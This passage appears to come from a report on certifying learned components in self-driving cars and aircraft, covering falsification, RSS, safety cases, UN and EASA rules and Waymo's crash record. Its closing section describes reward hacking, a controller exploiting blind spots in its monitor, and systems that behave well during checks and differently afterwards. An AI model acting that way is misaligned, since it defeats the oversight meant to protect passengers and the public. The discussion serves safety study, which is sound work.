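| Drive B | 12 | 7 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 |

Drive A passes and drive B fails. A pass/fail test would show only that drive A passed, but the margin also shows how close it came to failing. Suppose the car ahead braked at 5 m/s² in drive A. The search program tries 6 m/s², and the margin drops to 0.4. It then tries 7 m/s², which produces drive B, so it finds a violation in three simulations.

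Real searches are harder because the program can vary the whole course of the drive. In a test problem from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a vehicle starts at rest and the search chooses how much throttle and brake to apply at every moment. As the program varies the drive, the closest approach can shift from one moment to another, causing a jump in the rate at which the margin changes. The search can also get stuck at a low value that isn't the lowest. Methods that follow a slope downhill therefore work badly, and researchers have tried many others. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites searches based on ant colonies and on reinforcement learning.

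Falsification suits learned components because the requirement is about the distance between two cars, so nobody has to define what a car looks like to a camera. But the simulator has to produce realistic camera images, and the search will never find a failure that depends on something the simulator doesn't model, such as glare on wet asphalt.

Finding a counterexample is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. If the search finds nothing, the car may be safe or the search may have missed the dangerous scenarios. The search also gives no probabilities, so engineers still need traffic data to decide whether a failure is a priority or would almost never happen.

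### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another approach is to write down rules of driving and prove that a car that follows them avoids collisions. The best-known rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Mobileye published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses the legal duty of care mathematically. It doesn't try to rule out every crash, which no rules could do, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. Its five basic rules include not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly.

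The rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

d = v_r·T + a·T²/2 + (v_r + a·T)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and T is the time the rear car needs to respond. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at B, the hardest braking anyone expects, while the rear car keeps accelerating at a until it responds and then brakes at b or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

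Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with T = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m

The common advice to stay two seconds behind would give only 40 m. Other drivers would constantly cut in front of a robotaxi that left 56.5 m in city traffic. If its designers promise that it will brake at 6 m/s² or more, the required gap shrinks to about 36 m. The chosen numbers therefore matter as much as the proof, and the 2017 paper warns against driving so defensively that it confuses other people and blocks traffic.

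While the gap is large enough, the car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. When the gap is about to become too small, the car must make the "proper response" defined by RSS, which here is braking. This resembles the switch in a Simplex design. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions rather than a way of deciding how to drive. Researchers have since checked versions of the rules with formal tools, for example in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023).

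The proofs depend on constraints that apply to other drivers as well as to the car following the rules. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) calls these constraints the RSS responsibility principles. If the front car in the example hits a parked lorry, it decelerates at much more than 8 m/s², and its braking distance is close to zero. The rear car would need a gap of 81.5 m to stop in time. With a gap of 56.5 m and braking at only 4 m/s², it would hit the wreck at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h, even though it had followed every rule.

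One objection is that RSS settles who is to blame as well as what is safe. If another driver cuts in 10 m ahead and the two cars collide, the automated car is not at fault under RSS as long as it responded properly, even though anyone hurt in the crash is hurt just as badly. A company that helps write such rules helps define when its own products are at fault, and it could end up designing cars to avoid blame for crashes they could have prevented.

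Mobileye responds that any useful rule has to assume something about other people, and that its assumptions are at least stated openly, so a regulator can change them. Another of the five rules requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. This rule answers part of the objection, but it is much harder to turn into a formula than the rule on following distance. Some evidence suggests that doing so is worth the effort. When Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash and 82% in the role of the other driver.

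### Safety cases and UL 4600

Falsification, RSS and road tests each give a different kind of evidence, and somebody has to judge whether the combined evidence is enough. For this, companies write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, the arguments for them, and evidence that supports the arguments. AI laboratories have recently borrowed the idea.

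Take the claim that a robotaxi doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of hitting the car ahead on dry city streets. The argument could be that it keeps the RSS distance, that the distance is sufficient, and that the car can measure and maintain it. Each part needs its own evidence:

- A proof shows that the distance is sufficient if the assumptions hold.
- Traffic records show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s².
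- Track tests show that the robotaxi always achieves at least 4 m/s² with worn tyres and a full load.
- A list of triggering conditions, with test results, shows when the sensors misjudge the gap.
- Falsification runs show that a long search found no violation in the complete system.

When the argument is written out like this, an assessor can challenge specific parts of it. She might ask what happens on a wet street, and the company would have to extend the evidence to cover wet streets or keep the car off the road when it rains.

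UL 4600, published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, is a standard for safety cases, the arguments that a vehicle is safe enough, for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists what a safety case has to address, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance, and pedestrians who behave unexpectedly, but doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a maximum crash rate. Many of the entries are hazards that a design team could easily forget. The company has to address each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, and an independent assessor checks the result. The company also has to choose measurements that would show after launch if part of the argument was wrong.

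A list like this helps people remember hazards, but it can include only those that somebody has already thought of. Safety cases also have a built-in bias, because the company that writes the argument wants to sell the car. An assessor can reduce the bias but usually depends on the company for data.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Safety cases became part of international vehicle law on 24 June 2026, when the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves, at least in some conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before the vote, describes two texts with nearly the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea belong to this system. Global Technical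 Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

Both texts require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system, and monitor its cars on the road. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

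The standard of a competent and careful driver leaves a lot open to interpretation. In May the United Kingdom proposed explanatory wording that would let a manufacturer either compare its system with a model of a reference driver or define good behaviour directly (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The definition of a road user also caused debate. The organisation Sentient Futures asked for it to include animals, and some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

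Reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the date about a month away, while a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the binding regulation because governments have six months to object to a new regulation.

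National rules will take longer. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements. In the United States, NHTSA opened a consultation in July 2026 on voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. It will accept comments until July 2027. An American company can still launch a robotaxi without showing a federal agency a safety case.

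The rules are already leading to research, some of it by regulators. GlobalAutoRegs, which collects the forum's working papers, lists a European Commission study of warning signs before crashes. The study used driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Such indicators would help with monitoring, since near misses are far more common than crashes.

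### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the best evidence from real roads so far. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the cars' crashes per million miles with those of human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
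| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions, which caused injuries 88 times, about half as often as expected. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than expected.

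Waymo calculated the figures for human drivers from police reports and traffic data for the same areas, leaving out motorways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the first row would still show a reduction of about 74%. The methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and the data are public, although Waymo's own researchers did much of the work. The differences are too large to be due to chance.

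It is less clear whether the results apply to other places. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also combines many software versions, so the good record of older versions could make a dangerous new one hard to detect for a while.

The human average is also an easier baseline to beat than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules, because it includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

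Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to claim a result for deaths alone. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but their figure assumes no deaths during the test and uses a national death rate that includes motorways. Waymo uses its safety case to decide before each release whether its cars are safe enough, and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that decision was right.

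### Scenarios nobody thought of

Proofs can cover some unforeseen events. For example, the RSS distance is sufficient no matter why the front car brakes, as long as it brakes no harder than 8 m/s². Falsification can find combinations that engineers would not have thought of, but only among the factors the simulator can vary. A safety case adds no knowledge, but it can show where knowledge is missing.

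Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that finding and fixing surprises one at a time may never make a car safe enough. Whether he is right depends on whether the danger comes from a few common kinds of surprise or many rare ones. For example, two fleets could each meet a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles, the first because it faces 100 kinds that each occur once in a million miles, and the second because it faces 100,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion miles. After 10 million miles, both have recorded about 1,000 surprises. The first fleet has met practically every kind about ten times, so its engineers can remove nearly all the danger. The second has met only about 995 kinds, almost all of them once, so fixing every one would still leave 99% of the danger.

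A company can tell which situation it is in by using an estimate that I. J. Good developed from Alan Turing's wartime work. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past surprises whose kind has occurred only once. That share is close to zero for the first fleet and 99% for the second. The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, and someone has to decide which surprises count as the same kind. But it measures something about scenarios nobody has listed, which few methods in this field can do.

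Developers reply that a car doesn't need to recognise a mattress on the road to brake for it. One general response, such as slowing down when something is unclear, can handle thousands of surprises. Waymo adds that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet situations that are rare for one driver, and that its crash rate could not be so low if they handled those situations badly. It also cites RAND modelling in which waiting for a nearly perfect system leads to more deaths than deploying one that is slightly better than people.

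Waymo's record is good evidence against the stronger forms of Koopman's argument in the cities where it operates, but it is weaker evidence about very rare events. If some kind of crash has never happened in 271 million miles, its rate is probably below one in 90 million miles. American vehicles drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if all of them were Waymos, there could still be 35,000 of these crashes annually at that rate.

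Koopman also objects to judging safety by averages, because a car could save lives overall while putting some people, such as pedestrians, at greater risk. Waymo's figures are reassuring on this point, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. But the published figures aren't broken down for smaller groups, such as people in wheelchairs, so they can't show whether the cars are also safer for them.

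Unexpected problems may be harder to fix in the end-to-end systems that some developers now use, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the sensors to choosing the manoeuvre. In a paper for the UN group's October 2026 meeting, Japan warned that the behaviour of such systems is difficult to reproduce and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. Engineers could retrain the model on the scenario that went wrong, but they would have no corrected line of code to inspect, and the retraining could change how the car behaves in other scenarios.

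## What authorities ask of learned components

Retraining complicates certification because an authority approves one version of a product and retraining produces another. Rules for learned components have to specify what evidence a developer must provide for a trained network, and what happens when the network changes. EASA has written the most about this. Its central idea is learning assurance, in which evidence about the data, the training and the network's behaviour on new inputs makes up for the lack of a trace from requirements to weights.

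None of this is binding yet. EASA calls the second version of its concept paper (2024) a first set of usable objectives and says it isn't definitive guidance. Companies can still use it to prepare an application, and the agency can refer to it in a certification project.

### Learning assurance, step by step

One example in EASA's paper is a visual landing system, which the agency studied with the Swiss company Daedalean. In such a system, a camera in the nose of a small aircraft might film the approach, and a network would mark the four corners of the runway in each picture. Ordinary code would then calculate where the aircraft is.

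The developer first works out how accurate the network has to be. If the camera covers 60 degrees across 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide fills about 29 pixels from 3 km away. An error of one pixel in that width changes the calculated distance by about 3.5%, or 105 metres. At 1 km, the runway fills 86 pixels and the same error changes the distance by about 12 metres. If the system is required to know the distance to within 5%, the network's error in the width at 3 km can therefore be at most 1.4 pixels.

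The calculation only works if the code has the runway's width. A 30-metre runway 3 km away looks as wide as a 45-metre runway 4.5 km away. So the developer has to declare an operational domain, including runway widths, distances, approach angles, light and weather. EASA wants one description for the whole system and a more detailed one for the network. The first might specify "daylight" and the second the lowest permitted height of the sun. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft third version of the concept paper, EASA treats these descriptions as a substitute for traceability.

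The domain then determines which data the developer needs. The data have to be correct, complete (they cover the whole domain) and representative (their proportions match those in service). The last two requirements can conflict. If 1% of landings are in snow, a representative test set of 10,000 approaches contains only 100 snowy ones. Even if the detector handles all 100, its failure rate in snow could still be about 3%. The developer therefore has to collect extra snowy approaches and report their results separately.

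Somebody also has to mark the true corners in every picture. If an AI tool does this, EASA would let the company skip qualifying the tool only if something else fully checks its output, which is expensive for a million pictures.

During training, the developer has to balance two kinds of error. Bias is the error that remains on average when the developer trains the network many times on different samples of data. Variance measures how much the answers differ between those trainings. Leaving aside noise in the data,

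average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the aircraft is 1,000 metres away, and the trained versions estimate 1,020 metres on average with a typical spread of 30 metres. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, 20² + 30² = 1,300, so a typical error is about 36 metres. A more flexible network usually has less bias but may have more variance.

The developer then has to show generalisation, meaning that the network also works on pictures it hasn't seen. With n independent test pictures, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

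true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 10,000 test pictures and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that fails on 0.5% of the test pictures could fail on up to 1.7% of new ones.

A guarantee from the training data alone is much weaker. Training picks a network because it fits those data, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced. If the weights take up B bits, the term becomes √((B·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). One of the small collision-avoidance networks has 13,000 weights, or 416,000 bits at 32 bits each. Bringing the term down to one percentage point would take about 1.4 billion examples. Networks that read camera images are usually far larger and would need even more. Sharper bounds exist, but developers rely heavily on a separate test set.

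The test pictures also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 10,000 in fewer than six one-minute approaches, which are little evidence of how a network will perform on the world's runways. *CoDANN II*, a study by EASA and Daedalean of spotting other aircraft, covers the use of conventional software to combine a network's answers from several pictures. Errors on those pictures may also be related. If the network failed on 1% of pictures at random, it would fail five times in a row once in ten billion tries. But if the cause is low sun, it will probably fail on all five.

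Robustness evidence covers inputs disturbed by, for example, a dirty lens, vibration or a few faulty pixels. Developers can test these cases or, for very small disturbances, use the network verifiers described earlier.

The developer then implements the trained network on the aircraft's computer, and may compress its weights from 32 bits to 8 to make it fit. The developer must show that the installed network still behaves like the trained one. Engineers draw the whole development process as a W. The first V covers the steps from requirements through data to a trained model, and the second covers the steps from that model to a tested program on the aircraft.

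Once the system is in service, the operator continues to monitor agreed performance indicators for drift, for example after airports repaint their runway markings. The aircraft may also carry a monitor that warns when a picture is unlike anything in the training data. This addresses a worry of the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, that a system could leave its domain and produce a made-up answer without warning. However, the monitor's reliability depends on how well it measures the difference between a picture and the training data.

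How much evidence EASA wants depends on the harm a failure could do and on how much authority the system has. It sorts systems into four levels:

| Level | Who decides | Runway detector at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system has no link to a decision | Sorts recorded video for later analysis |
| 1 | The human, with help from the system | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | The system acts and the human oversees it | Steers the approach while the pilot watches |
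| 3 | The system, with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands an aircraft that has no pilot |

### The limits in the November 2025 proposal

EASA's notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, would turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's demands on high-risk systems. The proposal covers level 1 and 2 systems that use supervised learning (from labelled examples) or unsupervised learning (from patterns in unlabelled data). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will cover reinforcement learning, generative AI and systems that reason from stored knowledge later.

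Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the agency also said it would initially limit how critical an AI system may be. The effect depends on where the agency sets the limit. A system that outlines the runway on the display of a pilot who can already see it might need only software level D, like the altitude network that the FAA accepted from Collins. A detector used to land an airliner in fog could kill everyone on board if it failed, so it would need level A, the first level any cap would exclude.

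A company can avoid part of this by adding a trusted component. For example, the aircraft could compare the detector's position estimate with one from an approved navigation receiver and abandon the approach if the two disagree. Safety would then depend less on the network. This doesn't help at an airfield where the camera is the only source of position.

The proposal also bars safety-related systems from learning while in service, because all the evidence concerns one fixed set of weights. If the weights change after approval, the test results no longer apply to the network in use. If an airline flew 500 aircraft and each detector learned from its own landings, after a month there would be 500 different networks under a single type certificate.

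Developers may still retrain a network on the ground, but they must then test the new version and release it as a documented change. The ban on learning during operation would rule out the self-learning autopilot in ASTM's runtime assurance standard, unless EASA decided that the autopilot's trusted backup made the learning part irrelevant to safety.

The pilots' association would go further than EASA. It told Halldale that AI should not have even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable there. Taken literally, this would rule out much of level 2 and most neural networks.

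EASA opened the proposal to public comment for three months. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency's responses and a second proposal were still pending. EASA plans for the second proposal to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation, from air taxis to ground handling. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported that it was planned for 2026, but there was no sign of it by early October.

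### Reinforcement learning and aircraft without a human present

The proposed third version of the concept paper, Issue 03, covers most of what the NPA postpones, including reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 operations, in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

Reinforcement learning makes the data objectives harder to apply, because nobody assembles a labelled data set in advance. A landing controller might practise in a simulator and earn rewards for touching down near the centre line. Its own commands determine which situations it sees, so a controller that soon learns to fly steady approaches gets little practice at rescuing bad ones. A detector that only draws an outline doesn't have this problem, because its output doesn't directly move the camera. The developer of such a controller has to justify the scenarios and the simulator as well as the data they produce.

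Symbolic AI draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. For example, it might combine rules about wind, wet runways and fuel, and recommend another airport. People can read each rule, but no one has written down every conclusion that thousands of rules can produce together. The evidence therefore concerns whether the stored knowledge is correct and complete. The draft also allows large language models (the technology behind chatbots), under strict limits on criticality.

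For level 3, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight. With remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. This works only if the system detects the problem early enough. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute takes about 17 seconds to reach the ground from 200 feet, which is very little time for someone who wasn't following the approach. With delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring instead of a person. This resembles the monitor in runtime assurance and raises the same question of whether one fault could disable both systems.

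Under the draft, certification would also count the lives a system saves, which it has traditionally not done. If a developer can show that a system makes flying safer overall, the system's required assurance level could be reduced by one step. The reduction wouldn't apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would decide each case. The idea is sensible for something like a warning system that prevents runway collisions, but the benefit is hard to measure before the system enters service. The draft suggests shadow operations, in which the system runs on real flights without controlling anything and engineers compare its output with what happened.

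Comments on Issue 03 were due by 12 August 2026, and EASA does not appear to have published a final version by early October. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for level 2 or for level 3 with a human able to override, and none before 2050 for level 3 without human override.

### The joint industry standard

EASA has set objectives for what developers should show, and industry is writing a standard on how to show it. SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. If the FAA and EASA both recognise it, as they did DO-178C, a developer could prepare most of the evidence once for both.

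The draft covers models that developers train before the aircraft enters service and then freeze. It fits between two existing processes. System engineers first decide what the learned part must do and how critical it is. The developers then define its domain, collect data, train the model and write a precise description of it, including the weights. Programmers can then write code under DO-178C and trace each line to that description. This restores traceability for the program, but no one can tell from the description why a particular weight has its value.

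The committee has made slow progress. By August 2025 it had published only a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting. The slides gave June 2026 as the target for the standard. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027.

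### The American approach

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's full list of objectives. Its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance (2024) sets out principles for developing a safety assurance method. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which changes in operation. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses, gain experience and rely on industry standards where it can. One principle is to avoid personifying AI, because calling a machine a colleague can obscure which person or company is responsible for it. EASA, by contrast, calls the upper part of level 2 "human-AI teaming".

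For now, an American applicant negotiates a means of compliance for its own product, as Collins did. This allows a simple product to be approved before general rules exist, but the next applicant learns little about what it will have to show. The UK's aviation authority, the CAA, is taking a middle route. It has drafted a special condition, which is an extra requirement for features that existing rules didn't foresee. The condition borrows EASA's framework because the specifications for small aeroplanes don't deal adequately with machine learning.

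### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for cars

The car industry got a published document before aviation did. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form in which SOTIF was also first published, and following it is voluntary.

ISO 26262 and SOTIF divide dangers by cause, but the same wrong output from a learned component can have several causes. If a car's camera network misses a pedestrian, radiation may have changed a stored weight, a bug may have damaged the file during conversion, or the training data may have contained too few people in dark coats. The first two are faults under ISO 26262, while the third is an inadequacy under SOTIF. ISO/PAS 8800 covers all three in one analysis of the AI component and requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

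The specification also treats a data set much like an engineered part. Developers write requirements for it, design it, check it, analyse how its defects could cause harm and maintain it after release. If the network misses people in dark coats, the analysis might lead developers to require more night pictures, and they would then test the network again to see whether the pictures helped. The specification also covers monitoring and retraining after sale, which matters because carmakers can send new weights to cars already on the road.

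There is no general pass mark, so the carmaker has to derive the acceptable error rate from the vehicle's safety goals and defend its choice. A supplier and a carmaker can therefore both follow the document and still disagree about whether a network is good enough.

### Evidence for one runway detector

The table lists the evidence a developer would probably need for a detector that outlines the runway for the pilot. The last column applies the car rules by analogy, as if the detector found lane edges for a driver.

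| Subject | EASA's learning assurance | FAA, case by case | ISO/PAS 8800 with the older car standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | One domain for the system, a finer one for the network | A domain agreed for this product | Road conditions and the range of camera inputs |
| Data | Proof of correct labels, coverage and independence | An account of the training data | Data requirements and analysis of data defects |
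| Training | Records, choice of model, bias and variance | An account of the process | Records and reasons for design choices |
| New inputs | Test results with a statistical bound, robustness tests | Test results that the FAA accepts for this use | Tests against error targets set by the maker |
| Installation | Comparison of trained and installed networks | DO-178C evidence for the software | ISO 26262 evidence for hardware and software |
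| The user | What the pilot sees when the network is unsure | Why the pilot can catch an error | Foreseeable misuse by the driver |
| After release | Monitoring, retraining only on the ground | Approval of significant changes | Field monitoring and controlled updates |

If ED-324 appears and both authorities recognise it, the first two columns should move closer together.

### Do the limits hold research back?

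Demand for these kinds of evidence has produced some research. Airbus Protect and two partners spent two years on the MLEAP project looking for concrete means of compliance, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's notice of the project's final report. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the network's domain from a description of the whole operation, using collision avoidance as its example. Its stated purpose is to align with future EASA requirements. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports three years of work on verification methods.

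The rules can also change companies' choice of technology. EASA has noticed that high safety standards push some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI. Research money then goes to methods that are easier to defend to an authority, which may not be the ones that perform best.

The cap on criticality probably suppresses less than it seems to. Nobody can yet show from test pictures that a network fails less than once in a billion hours, so companies would face much the same obstacle without the cap. The cap also gives them a reason to pay for trusted monitors. According to AIN, the agency wants to encourage experiments in lower-risk areas. Service records from those areas could later support raising the cap.

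The postponement of reinforcement learning looks temporary, since draft guidance is already out and an industry analysis is due next year, so researchers working on its safety can reasonably expect a customer. Continued learning is also barred, but aircraft makers have little reason to pay for a way to keep a system safe while it changes itself, because retraining on the ground is already an acceptable substitute in civil aviation. Military programmes such as DARPA's Assured Autonomy have funded work on this problem, but a manufacturer that follows EASA's proposal can sell its aircraft without solving it.

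## What the standards do not ask for: safety of systems with goals of their own

A manufacturer can avoid the problem of learning in service and still get its product approved. It can also avoid the problem of systems with goals of their own, which choose actions to bring about outcomes their designers did not intend. Such a system doesn't have to be conscious or hostile. A chess program finds the weak point in its opponent's defence without having any feelings about the opponent, and a system trained to earn points can find the weak point in its supervision in much the same way. The standards for cars and aircraft neither forbid such systems nor include a test for them, mainly because of how the standards divide up the causes of danger.

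### What the scope clauses cover

The table compares the scope of three standards, using the 2019 edition of SOTIF.

| Standard | Dangers it covers | Dangers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Systems that work as designed |
| SOTIF | Functions inadequate for their purpose, and reasonably foreseeable misuse by people | Faults under ISO 26262, direct harm from the technology (such as a laser sensor damaging an eye), deliberate alteration |
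| DO-178C | Aircraft software that doesn't do what its requirements call for | Mistakes in the requirements that the software team receives |

Most things that can go wrong with a learned component fit somewhere in the middle column. For example, a delivery van's learned controller may start to follow other vehicles too closely. ISO 26262 applies if radiation has changed a stored weight, and SOTIF applies if the training data contained too little heavy traffic. But the controller may also have learned that following closely saves time and that its monitor doesn't react in certain positions. Nothing is broken in that case, and SOTIF comes closest to covering it because the function is inadequate in a broad sense. However, ISO's examples are failures to comprehend a situation or to cope with variations in sensor input, and this controller interprets the situation correctly.

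SOTIF also excludes "feature abuse", its term for intentionally altering how the system operates, such as when a driver rewires the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The exclusion doesn't specify who does the altering. Read literally, it would also cover a car that altered its own operation, although the drafters almost certainly had people in mind.

DO-178C is the strictest of the three standards about behaviour that nobody asked for. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers have to link the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. Behaviour that served a hidden goal would have no requirement behind it, so in principle the standard rules it out. An auditor might find such behaviour in hand-written code, but in a neural network the requirements can be traced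 only to a file of weights, which an auditor can't read the way they read code.

### Reward hacking in ISO/IEC TR 5469

In this family of documents, one paragraph on reward hacking appears to come closest to the problem. Reward hacking is when a system finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. The paragraph is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems of all kinds. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged.

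Its example is a camera that earns rewards for detecting people, so it learns to follow them around and may miss something critical elsewhere. To illustrate with invented numbers why training would lead to this, suppose the camera sweeps four areas, spends 15 seconds a minute on each, and earns one point for every second it sees a person. A guard always stands in one area, and each of the other three has someone in it 10% of the time. Sweeping earns 15 + 3 × 1.5 = 19.5 points a minute, while staying pointed at the guard earns 60.

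The paragraph offers two remedies. The first is an independent system that verifies the rewards the camera claims and learns to counter its tricks. In this example, every claim is true because there is a person in the picture, so a verifier that only caught false claims would approve them all. The verifier would have to learn that watching the same guard all day is useless, which would make it a second learned component that needs its own assurance.

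The other remedy is to train the reward function beforehand, based only on the desired outcome and with no direct link to the camera's main function. This should make it harder for the camera to influence its own score. But someone has to describe the desired outcome well enough to train on it, and the camera can still exploit any mistake in the description. The paragraph doesn't cover systems that behave well during checks and differently afterwards.

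None of this is compulsory, because a technical report is purely informative (Ladkin 2024, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*). Ladkin adds that courts may still treat such a document as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done, so a company that ignored it might have to explain why after an accident.

Ladkin also criticises the report's picture of AI, in which a model stores knowledge and an ordinary algorithm queries it. He compares this with a NASA experiment that followed the 1989 crash of a DC-10 in Sioux City, where the crew had lost all the aerodynamic controls and steered with the engines. NASA put a neural network in a similar airliner to turn the pilots' ordinary commands into changes of engine thrust, and the network kept learning in flight. Its output was a command to the engines, whereas the report's algorithm produces an output such as a prediction.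 Ladkin concludes that the report's reasoning doesn't carry over to such controllers as it stands. This matters for systems with goals because a system that pursues an outcome has to act to bring it about, although Ladkin's criticism isn't about goals.

The top level of the report's automation table covers systems that can modify their own goals or operating domain without outside control or oversight. This leaves out many important cases, such as the staring camera, which learned the wrong goal in training and never changed it.

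Treating a wrong goal as a design defect, which functional safety has always covered, doesn't help anyone find it. A wrong goal does seem to fit the report's definition of a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that people can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. But the established methods for avoiding such failures mostly compare a system with its specification, and the report acknowledges that developers of learned functions rely less on specifications and more on data.

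IEC 61508, the general standard on which the report builds, ranks three ways to reduce risk: a design that is safe in itself, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The report deals only with AI in the second and offers no methodology for the other two. Giving a system the right goals would belong to the first, safe design.

### EASA's exclusion of general AI

The draft third version of EASA's concept paper reportedly covers only artificial narrow intelligence, meaning systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft places artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do almost any job, "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". Neither EASA's announcement of the draft nor its paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities mentions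 this exclusion.

If the exclusion stays in the final version, it will do little for research on controlling very capable systems, because it doesn't specify what evidence would change the agency's mind. EASA also postponed reinforcement learning at first, but then drafted objectives for it, which gave researchers something to work towards.

A narrow system, such as the staring camera with its one job, can also have a goal of its own. The draft also includes large language models, which can do many jobs, so the boundary seems to depend on what a company uses a model for rather than what the model can do.

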